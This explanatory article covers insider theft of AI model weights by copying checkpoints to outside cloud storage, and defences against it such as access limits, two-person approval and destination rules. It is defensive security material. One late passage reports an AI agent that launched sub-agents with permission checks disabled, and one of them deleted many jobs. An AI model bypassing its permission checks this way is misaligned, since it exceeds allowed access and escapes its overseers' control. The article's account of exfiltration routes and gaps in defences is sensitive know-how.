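# Insider copying of AI model checkpoints to outside cloud storage

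## Why a copy made with a valid login looks like ordinary work

Insider copying of model checkpoints is theft in which someone with legitimate access to a company's AI models copies them to storage the company does not control. The copied files contain the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model on other machines. Security specialists call this exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation's control without permission. Developers plan for it without a public example to guide them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

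*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes this case in one sentence of Appendix K.2. It lists "developer channels" among the ways that weights could leave a company, and gives the example of a malicious or compromised developer who uses valid credentials to transfer full checkpoints to external storage such as Amazon S3. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. The paper also gives a more innocent example, in which a job on a shared cluster writes its weights to a location that everybody can read.

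The main text of the paper considers a different attacker, who has taken over an inference server (the machine that runs the model for customers) and smuggles the weights out in small pieces hidden inside ordinary-looking replies. The proposed defence re-runs a random sample of replies on a trusted server and flags those that the genuine model was unlikely to have produced. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, it slowed the leak by a factor of at least 200. To keep the mathematics clean, Rinberg and colleagues assume that customer traffic is the server's only link to the outside, and they explicitly exclude other routes, such as uploading the weights through a developer's laptop. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose, and they recommend separate controls on developers' access. Because the defence checks only replies, a company could check every one and still lose the whole model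 through its storage system.

### What a checkpoint holds and how large it is

Large training runs spread one model over thousands of processors that work in step, so a single failed machine stalls the entire job. The training software saves its state at intervals so that the job doesn't have to start over. SNIA's *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), a slide deck from a storage-industry association, says each save contains the model's parameters (weights), the states of the optimizer and random-number generator, and some descriptive metadata. The optimizer is the procedure that decides how far to adjust each parameter at each step, and it keeps running data on every parameter.

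The size of the weights follows from a multiplication:

size of the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter, a common format. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each parameter. Training software commonly stores both averages and a more precise copy of the parameter at four bytes each, which adds twelve bytes per parameter and brings the total to about 14 TB.

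Published benchmark figures agree well with this estimate. MLCommons, an industry consortium that tests AI hardware performance, defined four model sizes for its checkpoint storage test. In the table below, the middle column comes from the multiplication above and the right-hand column comes from MLCommons.

| Parameters | Weights alone, at 2 bytes each | Full checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 105 GB |
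| 70 billion | 140 GB | 912 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 5.29 TB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 15 TB |

In the largest case, the optimizer state takes up 13.2 TB of the 15 TB checkpoint. OpenSFS (2026), a non-profit group that supports the Lustre file system, gives a checkpoint size of 18 TB for the same benchmark model. By these figures, the full checkpoint is seven to nine times as large as its weights.

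To run a stolen model, a thief needs the weights, a short description of how they fit together, and enough hardware to hold them. The thief doesn't need the optimizer state, which is used to resume the original training run exactly where it left off. A defender who estimates the size of a theft from the size of a full checkpoint will therefore guess several times too high.

A thief who has the weights also avoids most of the developer's safety measures. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards around its Claude Opus 4 model, says the company guards weights above other assets because anyone who runs the model on outside hardware escapes its monitoring. Some of Anthropic's safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and these stay on the company's servers. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which Anthropic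 thinks further training would likely remove or bypass easily. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and distribute an unconstrained version at scale. It points to the commercial loss as well, since the weights of a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### Three conditions for a copy

Companies often keep checkpoints in object storage, a type of cloud service that holds files in named containers called buckets. To reach a bucket, a person or program sends the service a request over the network with a credential (a key, token or login) that proves who is asking. The service checks that the credential is real, which is called authentication. It then checks that identity's permissions, the rules about who may do what with which bucket, to decide whether to allow the request. This second check is called authorisation.

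To copy a checkpoint to an outside bucket, a person needs permission to read the checkpoint, a network route from where it is stored to the bucket, and permission to write to the bucket. If any one of these is missing, the copy fails.

An insider usually has permission to read checkpoint files as part of the job. People who fix training runs, test models or adapt them to new uses have often had direct access to the files, and in the K.2 scenario the developer's access is legitimate. A route for copying the files also tends to exist already, because machines that train models have to reach storage to load data and save their progress.

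The right to write is different because the owner of a bucket decides whose uploads it accepts. In a security blog post last updated in September 2025, AWS (Amazon Web Services, the Amazon division that runs S3) warns customers that a developer can set a bucket in a personal cloud account to accept their work credentials, and company data can then flow there, on purpose or by accident. AWS also describes developers bringing personal credentials into the company network and using those for the upload. In both cases, someone outside the company's authority has granted genuine permission to write to the bucket.

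Most proposed controls remove or weaken one of these conditions. Access limits and second approvals restrict the right to read. Isolated networks remove the route, and bandwidth caps narrow it. Destination rules withdraw the company's permission to write, so the outside owner's consent alone is no longer enough. Monitoring is the exception because it leaves all three conditions in place while defenders watch how people use them.

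### Why defences at the network's edge raise no alarm

Firewalls and other older perimeter controls sit where a company's network meets the internet and filter traffic by its address, its protocol or its resemblance to a known attack. *Building a Data Perimeter on AWS* (AWS, 2023) describes the reasoning behind them: in a company's own data centre, a trusted network and strong authentication form a boundary that keeps strangers out and data in. An insider copies data across this boundary without damaging any part of it.

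The login is real, so authentication succeeds. Even a much stricter design leaves this gap. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US standards agency NIST, describes how to build networks that don't trust a request just because it comes from inside. NIST expects this design to stop a hijacked account from accessing systems it has no reason to use. But it concedes that a malicious insider, or an attacker with valid credentials, may still access whatever the account has permission to access. Its example is a human resources employee's access to the employee database. The same applies to a developer's access to a bucket of checkpoints.

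Encryption hides the contents of the transfer from anything monitoring the network along the way. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that web services commonly encrypt their traffic, and that a company's firewall rules may already allow that traffic because employees use the same services at work. NIST adds that analysis tools may be unable to read some, possibly most, of the traffic on a company's network. They can still read the metadata, such as where a message came from and where it is going.

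Cloud storage makes a transfer's destination, the best remaining clue in ordinary network security, unreliable. *IAM is the perimeter* (2023), a post on a networking blog, explains that the addresses at which a cloud provider accepts storage requests are in public address space, outside any customer's private network. Buckets that belong to different customers share the provider's domain. Blocking that domain would cut the company off from its own checkpoints, but allowing it permits traffic to every customer's buckets. Only policies that check who owns a bucket can tell them apart.

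Sometimes the copy never crosses the company's network boundary. MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) covers transfers from one customer's account to another at the same provider. These can run through the provider's own interfaces and internal addresses, so they blend into normal traffic and may never use an external network connection. A security team that checks for large transfers out of the cloud may not check for large transfers within it. The entry is good evidence of how such traffic looks to a defender, but the groups MITRE names in it, such as Storm-0501, are outside attackers, so it doesn't show how often employees do this.

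Volume is the remaining clue, but it is more useful on some systems than on others. Rinberg and colleagues count both the size of model weights and the predictability of a model server's outgoing traffic as advantages for the defender. Both help on a server that answers customers, because it normally sends text, and terabytes of anything else would stand out. Inside a training cluster, predictability helps the insider instead, because the storage system routinely carries checkpoints.

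MLCommons has estimated how often large training runs should save checkpoints. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,000 processors, the run suffered 419 failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. A common rule of thumb is to save about twenty checkpoints between expected failures, so that a crash destroys no more than 5% of the work done since the previous crash. At Meta's failure rate, that comes to 155 checkpoints a day, or one about every nine minutes. For a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 processors, MLCommons projects 967 checkpoints a day, totaling more than 14,000 terabytes (TB) of data. One extra copy of a 15 TB checkpoint would add about 0.1% to that day's total.

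The MLCommons projection describes a hypothetical cluster, and measured systems seem to need less storage speed. Lockwood, of the storage company VAST Data, studied records of more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 real training jobs. He found that even trillion-parameter models needed only a few hundred gigabytes per second, compared with the 3.6 terabytes per second that MLCommons derives for its largest case. At Lockwood's rate, writing a 15 TB checkpoint still takes only about a minute, so a multi-terabyte write is unremarkable at either speed.

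But these writes go to the company's own storage, often in the same building as the processors. They show that terabytes routinely move within the training environment, but not how much data routinely leaves it. If little does, a large outgoing transfer would stand out, and a cap on outgoing data could stretch a theft over days or longer. An alarm on volume can therefore work if it measures data leaving the environment. An alarm on all storage traffic would either go off every few minutes or need a threshold too high to catch the theft of a checkpoint.

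### A stolen login and an insider's own

The K.2 scenario allows for a "malicious or compromised" developer. A malicious developer is an employee who has decided to take the model, while a compromised developer is one whose credentials an outsider is using, whether the employee was careless or did nothing wrong. The storage service receives the same valid key in both cases, so only the context in which the key is used might distinguish them.

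In a companion post on network controls, AWS gives the example of a developer who accidentally shares a credential in an email. An outsider obtains it and tries to reach company storage from a network that is not the company's. The credential is valid, but the company can refuse the request based on the network alone. Google Cloud also separates this risk from theft by malicious insiders when it describes its own perimeter product. The product counters the use of stolen credentials from unauthorised networks by accepting requests only from approved ones, and counters insider theft by stopping machines inside the perimeter from reaching storage outside it.

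AWS's general rule for a cloud perimeter is to allow access only if the identity is trusted, the network is expected and the resource (here, the destination bucket) is trusted. An outsider with an emailed key passes the identity check but fails the network check. The malicious developer, using a company laptop at a company desk, passes both and fails only the resource check. Relying on unfamiliar locations as a warning sign therefore works fairly well against the outsider but hardly at all against the employee.

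An insider can be hard to distinguish from an intruder using a stolen login. Anthropic lists the compromise of employees' laptops and phones among the main ways an attack could begin, and an intruder who works through a developer's own machine has the same location and network as the developer, as well as the same login. NIST expects a system that compares each request with an account's usual activity to detect an insider or intruder sooner than a traditional perimeter defense would. That comparison helps less when the account belongs to someone who reads checkpoints every working day, because one more read would hardly stand out.

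Intent is even harder to determine. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-software company SailPoint, said that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether malice, an honest mistake or a hijacked account explains the action. Booth would extend the word "insider" to machine accounts and AI agents, which also hold valid credentials. SailPoint sells products for this problem, which is a reason to discount his emphasis slightly, but the AWS warning about accidental uploads to personal accounts supports his factual claim.

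### Basic and sophisticated insiders

The US government's general definition of an insider threat, given in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, is the potential for an insider to use authorised access to an organisation, or an understanding of it, to do it harm, whether deliberate, careless or unintended. For model weights, this definition covers far too many people. A recruiter and a training engineer are both insiders, but only the engineer can open a checkpoint.

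Anthropic defines basic insider risk as risk from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insider risk comes from an insider who has persistent access or can request time-limited access. The names are misleading because the distinction has nothing to do with skill. A brilliant hacker in the finance department who cannot request access is a basic insider, while a new engineer of modest ability who can get into the training cluster is a sophisticated one. Taken literally, the definitions also overlap, because an employee who could request access but has not yet done so fits both. It makes sense to count that person as sophisticated, since they need only make a request to get access.

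A basic insider lacks the right to read, one of the three conditions, and has to get it through trickery or a break-in, which gives ordinary security a chance to catch the attempt. A sophisticated insider already has that right or can ask for it. The malicious developer in the K.2 scenario is therefore a sophisticated insider by definition, regardless of skill.

This distinction determines which insiders a company commits to stopping. Anthropic's report says that its Level 3 security standard covers basic insiders, but not sophisticated ones or those recruited or coerced by a state. The version history of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which underlies the standard, dates that wording to 14 May 2025, the month the standard took effect (Anthropic, 2023). Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic rewrote the whole policy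 in February 2026, and outside critics have disputed what the earlier text committed the company to, in posts such as *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*.

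## Limiting who can read the weights and requiring a second approval

Supporters of strict access limits consider read permission the best place to prevent copying, because a person who cannot read a checkpoint cannot copy it anywhere. Of the three conditions for a copy, it is also the one a company controls most completely. The company manages read permissions in its own systems, while the owner of an outside bucket decides who may write to it, and network routes multiply as engineers add machines and services. Removing an employee's read permission blocks every route that employee could use to copy the checkpoint, including routes the security team never thought of.

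Limiting who can read the weights also gives outsiders fewer useful targets, since they have less to gain from phishing or bribing an employee who lacks access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) likewise says that measures against insiders work against attackers who impersonate them.

The general principle is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. Model weights suit this principle because they are files, which a company can keep in a few places. A later RAND report contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which can leak through conversations, documents and visible screens.

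### RAND's advice and its adoption

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights ("attack vectors"). Some are ordinary hacking, such as attacks on outdated software. Others involve people, such as bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. The list also includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data.

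The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for increasingly capable attackers. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

RAND's urgent priorities for companies included gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which people use the weights. Gathering the copies has to come early, because a company cannot restrict access to copies it has lost track of. RAND judged most of its priorities feasible within about a year.

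RAND's advice becomes much stricter at SL3. Outside a physically isolated network, even authorised staff may not read the weights directly, because they could then easily copy them. They work through software that limits what they can take out. RAND suggests that at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under a tight output limit, at most 50 use the isolated network, and at most 20 can make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and nobody keeps permanent access.

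This was the first detailed public plan for protecting weights by limiting access, but parts of it are older. Two-person rules have long been used in security, and Anthropic had discussed one for model weights in a July 2023 blog post.

Adoption since then has been partial. Anthropic had a second-approval system in place by May 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, addresses the same subject in broader terms. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, lists protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insider threats among the code's security measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code requires adequate protection against unauthorised access and theft throughout a model's life. RAND's toughest proposals have less visible support. The ten security controls in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February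 2026) include neither a ban on reading weights directly nor a cap on the number of readers.

### Querying the model, running a job and reading the file

"Access to the model" can mean three different permissions, and only one of them has to include the ability to copy the weights.

A person with permission to query the model can send it an input and receive an output without access to the weights, which only the server reads. OpenAI said in an October 2023 statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that outsiders use its most capable models through an online interface, so the weights remain under its control.

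Permission to run a job lets a person submit work, such as a training run or a test, to the company's machines. The job opens the checkpoint through its own machine account, and the person receives the results. Permission to read the raw file lets the person open the checkpoint with their own account.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a new trillion-parameter checkpoint refuses harmless medical questions more often than the previous one did.

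- If she can query both checkpoints, she sends each of them 1,000 questions and counts the refusals. She receives a few megabytes of text, while the two sets of weights total about 4 terabytes. She learns how much the behaviour changed, but probably not why.
- If she can run an approved job, she can train the new checkpoint on corrected examples and test whether the refusals fall. The job saves the new weights to company storage, and she sees only the scores and error messages.
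- If she can read the raw files, she can load both checkpoints and compare them layer by layer with any tool she likes. She can also copy them.

The job permission doesn't protect the file if the researcher can freely write the code that the job runs, because she can have the job read the file for her. RAND therefore wants security staff to certify each function that accesses the weights, and it warns that even a function that returns a single weight could reveal the whole model if someone called it often enough. For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), it proposes two narrow functions. One runs inputs through the model and returns the final layer's output. The other takes gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, and passes them back through the model. Researchers could then direct the training without seeing the weights.

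### Two-party control at Anthropic

Some work still requires access to the weights themselves. Anthropic handles these requests with a system that it calls two-party control, which has four steps:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity.
2. The employee gives a justification for the request.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time it is made.
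4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

The key stops a thief who has only a password. Investigators can compare the justification with what the employee later did. With a second approval required, one dishonest employee or hijacked account can't gain access alone. The expiry stops permissions from piling up as people change projects. Anthropic says the system also leaves its security team with less access to monitor.

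By February 2026, Anthropic also required privileged cloud identities, the accounts that control sensitive cloud resources, to log in again every hour. The stated purpose is to limit how long a thief can use stolen credentials. This does little against an employee with valid credentials, who can log in again. An hour is also a long time inside a training cluster, where writing a full checkpoint to storage can take about a minute.

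Outsiders know more about how these controls are designed than about how strictly Anthropic applies them. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as unfinished work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, Anthropic's list of ten controls still included second approvals and hourly logins that summer. But Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten, without identifying which ones.

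### Dual authorisation and staff vetting in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what RAND's highest security level, SL5, might require in practice. It is an early draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

One of its rules, AC-3(2), comes from NIST's catalogue of security controls and requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before they take effect. Thiergart and colleagues would have companies choose the commands, with an emphasis on operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted staff. Software would enforce the rule, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. Under Anthropic's system, approval covers a period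 of access, whereas this rule can require approval for each sensitive operation.

The draft also sorts every job in the company into one of five sensitivity levels, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for weight custodians. The obligations that staff accept become stricter at each stage:

| Level | Obligations in the access agreement |
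|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Acknowledgement of the two-person rule and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the job |

Everyone completes a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND's SL3 requires extensive screening more often, every six months, for anyone with access to the weights, but the SL5 draft adds intensive monitoring of custodians between screenings.

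A private employer can't investigate people the way a government can. Thiergart and colleagues concede that companies may need government help to vet staff well enough for SL5. They cite the weakness of private vetting as a reason to require two people.

### How approval can fail

A second approver adds little protection if that person approves everything. Anthropic has seen a similar problem with its programming agent, Claude Code, whose commands usually need an employee's approval before they run. Anthropic found that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant, probably because almost every command was harmless and people stopped being careful. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

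Requests to read the weights should be much rarer and more serious, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests moving routine work to queries and approved jobs, so that each remaining request is unusual enough to get attention. RAND would also have security staff review sensitive actions before they go ahead, even if this causes a significant delay. Anthropic's descriptions of two-party control don't include how often approvers refuse. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, since most requests are presumably honest. A company could learn more by planting bad requests and counting how many are approved.

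Two employees can also work together. NIST's commentary on AC-3(2) suggests rotating the approval duty so that an insider cannot count on a particular colleague. If the system picks an approver at random from 20 people, one of whom is an accomplice, a suspicious request has a one in 20 chance of reaching the accomplice. With only three approvers, the chance is one in three, so reducing the number of custodians makes rotation less effective. RAND's rule for full copies partly compensates for this by requiring a senior executive among the approvers. An insider who looks for an accomplice also risks being reported by the colleague they approach.

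Requiring a second approval is harder for automated jobs, because a large training run may save a checkpoint every few minutes and nobody can approve each one by hand. The job's machine account therefore needs standing permission, and anyone who can change the job's code can use it. AI agents can also bypass checks that depend on someone asking for permission. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because of the deletions. This was apparently an accident, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

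The best response is to restrict what each machine account can reach and to require the second approval for code changes rather than for reading the weights. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this rule. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and cryptographically signed code inside weight enclaves, which are isolated network segments containing the systems that handle the weights. Reviewing code is slow, but a reviewer can see what a program will do before it runs, while someone approving a login can't.

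Researchers may object that they need many checkpoints and can't work through a few custodians. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces would ease the conflict, because most uses of a model don't require free access to its full weights.

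That is convincing for testing and routine fine-tuning, but less so for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, because those researchers often don't know in advance what they will need to examine. RAND acknowledges that popular interpretability and debugging tools need the full weights and would fail its SL3 rules. These researchers could still run their own code under an output limit or work on an isolated network, but both would slow them down.

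The most serious weakness is that approval controls who can read the weights but not what they do afterwards. The researcher in the example might get permission to compare two checkpoints for an afternoon. Comparing and copying both start with reading the same files, and her approver can't know which she will do. RAND's separate approval for full copies helps only if the software prevents direct reading, since anyone who can read the whole file can copy it without asking again. The company needs another way to stop uploads by the few people who must have the raw weights.

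## Blocking writes to storage accounts the company does not own

A destination rule lets a researcher read checkpoints but blocks her from uploading them to any account outside the company. To compare two checkpoints, for example, she has to open the files and save her results. She can do both in company storage, so she has almost no reason to copy the weights to an account somebody else owns. The company doesn't have to guess what she plans to do with the files, because the rule applies only when she tries to send them somewhere.

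Blocking these writes interferes with very little legitimate work. Engineers regularly download public datasets and software from outside accounts, but they seldom need to upload weights to one. Google Cloud suggests letting people with access to sensitive data read public datasets but not write to them. Requiring a second approval slows down everyone who needs the weights, while a destination rule affects only the few people with a real reason to send them elsewhere, who can ask for an exception.

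The rule also refuses a thief, a careless employee and an intruder with a stolen login alike, so nobody has to work out who made the request or why. Because honest staff would rarely cause a refusal, each refusal is worth investigating.

Supporters of access limits can reasonably reply that a researcher whose upload is blocked still has the files and can look for another way to copy them out of the company. The disagreement is largely about how many other ways exist and whether the company can block them.

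### How a data perimeter works

Cloud providers sell the tools for destination rules as part of a larger system called a data perimeter, which also checks identity and network. AWS's *Perimeter overview* writes the three tests as a logical condition:

access in the perimeter ⇒ trusted identity ∧ trusted resource ∧ expected network

The arrow means "only if" and the symbol ∧ means "and". A request that fails any of the three tests is denied, and one that passes all three can still be denied if the person lacks ordinary permission to open that particular file. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters*, a chapter of its user guide, therefore calls the perimeter a coarse-grained control that adds to least privilege but doesn't replace it.

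To apply the second test, the storage service has to identify who owns the bucket. AWS lets a company group all its cloud accounts into one "organisation" with its own identification number, and the company writes that number into its rule. AWS then compares that number with the one for the organisation that owns the target bucket, and refuses the request if the two differ or if the bucket's owner belongs to no organisation. A developer's personal account may well belong to none.

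A developer could set up a personal bucket to accept uploads from a work login, but an upload between two accounts needs permission from both. The company's rule denies permission on the work side, so the upload fails even if the developer's work account has broader permissions.

The ownership check also catches copies between two customers of the same provider, which a monitor at the company's network boundary can miss. It works regardless of the route the data takes, because the provider performs the check when deciding whether to accept the request.

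### Three places to put a rule

A company can attach rules to its identities, to its storage, or to the network route between its machines and the storage service. The information available to a rule depends on where it is attached.

A rule on identities, which AWS calls a service control policy, covers the company's own users and programs wherever they connect from. It can check who owns the target bucket and which network the request came from. But it has no effect on identities the company doesn't own, such as a developer's personal login.

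A rule on storage, which AWS calls a resource control policy, covers every request to the company's own buckets, including requests from outsiders. It can check who is making a request and from which network, so it keeps outsiders away from a checkpoint even if a developer has accidentally opened the bucket to them. It doesn't cover uploads to an outside bucket, because the company can't attach a rule to a bucket it doesn't own.

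A rule on a network route covers only the requests that take that route. In AWS, the route can run through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between a customer's cloud network and a service such as S3. The company attaches a policy to the endpoint, and the policy can check both the identity making a request and the bucket it targets, even if the company owns neither.

The table shows what each rule does with the four combinations of identity and bucket when the request passes through the endpoint and the endpoint policy checks both. "Foreign" means outside the company's organisation.

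| Identity | Bucket | Rule on company identities | Rule on company storage | Rule on network route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Company | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Company | Foreign | Refuses | Doesn't apply | Refuses |
| Foreign | Company | Doesn't apply | Refuses | Refuses |
| Foreign | Foreign | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Refuses |

The upload in the K.2 scenario usually falls in the second row. Two separate rules block it, so a mistake in one doesn't let the upload through. AWS points out that the bucket check at the endpoint is strictly redundant if the endpoint admits only company identities and the identity rule limits those identities to company buckets. AWS still recommends the check as a second layer.

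In the last row, the difficult case, a developer reads a checkpoint with a work login and then tries to upload it to a personal bucket with a personal login. The company owns neither the identity nor the bucket used in the upload, so only the rule on the route can stop it. A company that relied on identity rules alone would have this gap even if every rule were correct.

The endpoint policy has to name the company's organisation explicitly. AWS warns against a policy that only requires the identity and the bucket to belong to the same organisation. Under that policy, a request using an outsider's login and that outsider's own bucket would pass. The looser wording is safe in an identity rule, because the rule applies only to the company's own identities.

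### Why a firewall rule is too broad

An ordinary firewall can't tell one customer's bucket from another's. Microsoft's *Virtual network service endpoint policies for Azure Storage* describes the same problem in Azure, where standard network rules can block outgoing traffic except to the storage service in a chosen region, but that exception covers every customer's account in the region.

Microsoft's endpoint policies solve this with a list of approved storage accounts. A company attaches the list to a subnet, a section of its cloud network. Machines in that subnet can then reach only the listed accounts. A list can cover a single account or every account under one subscription, the unit Azure uses to group a customer's resources. Like an AWS endpoint policy, this rule applies to the network route.

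Microsoft also lets a company place its storage accounts inside a network security perimeter, where they can communicate freely with each other. In the strict setting, Azure denies all other public traffic in both directions unless an administrator has written a rule to allow it.

Google's equivalent is VPC Service Controls. An administrator draws a perimeter around chosen projects and services. A copy between two buckets succeeds if both are inside the perimeter and, according to Google Cloud, fails if one is outside. Google keeps this system separate from the one that grants permissions to individuals, so a permission granted by mistake doesn't switch off the perimeter.

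The three providers have converged on the same idea, which is some evidence that customers need it. Their guides explain how the rules decide each request but don't give figures on how often the rules have stopped an insider. The providers also sell the clouds they describe. The logic of the table is sound, but it is harder to judge how completely a real company applies the rules to its identities, buckets and routes.

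### Anthropic's storage restrictions and network source policies

Two of the ten security controls in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* belong to a data perimeter. One of them, cloud storage restrictions, uses the cloud providers' policy systems to prevent anyone from writing model weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. It addresses the K.2 scenario more directly than the other nine controls. The report describes it in one sentence, which doesn't specify where the rules are applied or what exceptions they have.

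The other control, network source policies, blocks operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations. Anthropic says this is meant to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines. A token is a temporary credential that a system issues after login, and anyone who obtains one can usually use it.

The policy works well against an outsider with a stolen token, because the outsider's own server is not on an approved network. Microsoft makes the same argument for Azure's perimeter, giving the example of an attacker who has phished an employee's password.

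A source policy does little by itself against a developer at a company machine, whose requests come from an approved network. It still helps against insiders indirectly, because a developer who can read checkpoints only from approved networks can't log in from home or a café and download the weights there. The file has to go first to a machine inside the company's network, where the company can control the route out. This makes the last row of the table easier to defend.

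Applying source policies to every identity is difficult because, according to AWS, many cloud services make requests on a customer's behalf from the provider's own networks, and a blanket rule would break those services. AWS suggests putting the network rule on storage first, then on the identities whose credentials are most likely to be misused. Anthropic's version covers privileged resources, which fits that advice.

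### Exceptions for partners and other clouds

Some buckets the company does not own are legitimate destinations. The company may exchange data with a partner or use a service that keeps files in the provider's buckets. AWS gives the example of a machine-learning service whose pre-trained models are stored in AWS-owned buckets. An administrator has to write an exception for each case.

Exceptions to the block must be narrow to be safe. For a partner's bucket, AWS recommends a rule that checks both the bucket's name and the number of the account that owns it, because the partner might delete the bucket and a stranger could then create one with the same name. AWS also advises against a general exception for requests that its services make on a user's behalf, and recommends naming particular services instead, because some services can write to buckets owned by anyone.

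Even a narrow exception could let weights out, because the rule checks who owns the bucket but not what is in the file. A bucket approved for test results would also accept weights. The best safeguard is to separate permission to read checkpoints from permission to write to the partner's bucket. Google Cloud's suggested goals include keeping people with privileged access from also having access to partner resources. If only a dedicated machine account can write to the partner's bucket, and that account can't read checkpoints, the exception is of little use to someone who wants to steal a model.

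These writes are harder to block when a company uses several clouds. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's platforms, so it presumably has to move weights between providers routinely. An AWS organisation ID does not apply to Google's storage service, so from inside AWS, uploads to the company's own Google bucket and to an employee's both look like traffic to another company.

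Each cloud therefore needs its own perimeter, and the company needs a controlled path between them. One workable design lets a single transfer program move approved checkpoints to a fixed list of destinations and blocks all other traffic to other providers' storage. Each new provider adds work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects weight security to get harder partly because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

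### Protecting the rules from the people who manage them

An administrator who can edit the perimeter can add an exception for any bucket, including their own. A destination rule therefore still requires trusting some people, but it reduces the number who could defeat it from everyone who reads checkpoints to the smaller group who can change the policy.

The group of people who can change these controls can easily grow larger than intended. In Azure, anyone with write access to a virtual network can configure its endpoint policies, according to Microsoft, and engineers may have that access for unrelated reasons. Google Cloud perimeters are managed centrally by default, but a company can delegate parts of the job. Some AWS exceptions depend on tags, which are labels attached to an identity. Someone who can edit the tags can grant an exception without changing the policy, so AWS tells customers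 to protect the tags from unauthorised changes.

Separation of duties is the most useful remedy. No employee should have permission both to change the perimeter and to read weights. A dishonest employee with one of these permissions would then have to recruit someone with the other to carry out the theft. The company should check the separation regularly, because people who change jobs often keep their old permissions.

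A company can add protection by writing its policies as code, storing them in one place and requiring a second person to approve every edit. Google Cloud recommends deploying buckets this way, with human or automated review before changes take effect. RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code suits a perimeter policy well because adding a destination changes only a few lines of text for the reviewer to check.

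According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, automated systems now review changes to the company's infrastructure code before engineers merge them. Automated review suits a company that changes its systems many times a day, but it would be sensible to keep a human reviewer for the few files that define the perimeter.

### Configuration drift and continuous testing

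A perimeter can also fail without an attack, because engineers add accounts, networks and services that may lack a rule the older ones have. AWS notes that a company typically has to apply endpoint policies to each cloud network separately. In Azure, a subnet that uses storage endpoints but has no policy can reach every account in the service, so one forgotten subnet could leave open a path the company believes it has closed.

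Trial settings create a similar risk. Google offers a dry run mode, which logs the requests a perimeter would have blocked without blocking them. Azure's network security perimeter starts in a transition mode, in which a storage account falls back on its old firewall settings when no perimeter rule allows a connection. These modes are useful because a sudden block could stop a training run, but a perimeter left in one gives much less protection than it appears to. Microsoft warns that malicious actors may exploit the transition period to take data, and urges customers to switch to the enforced mode as soon as possible.

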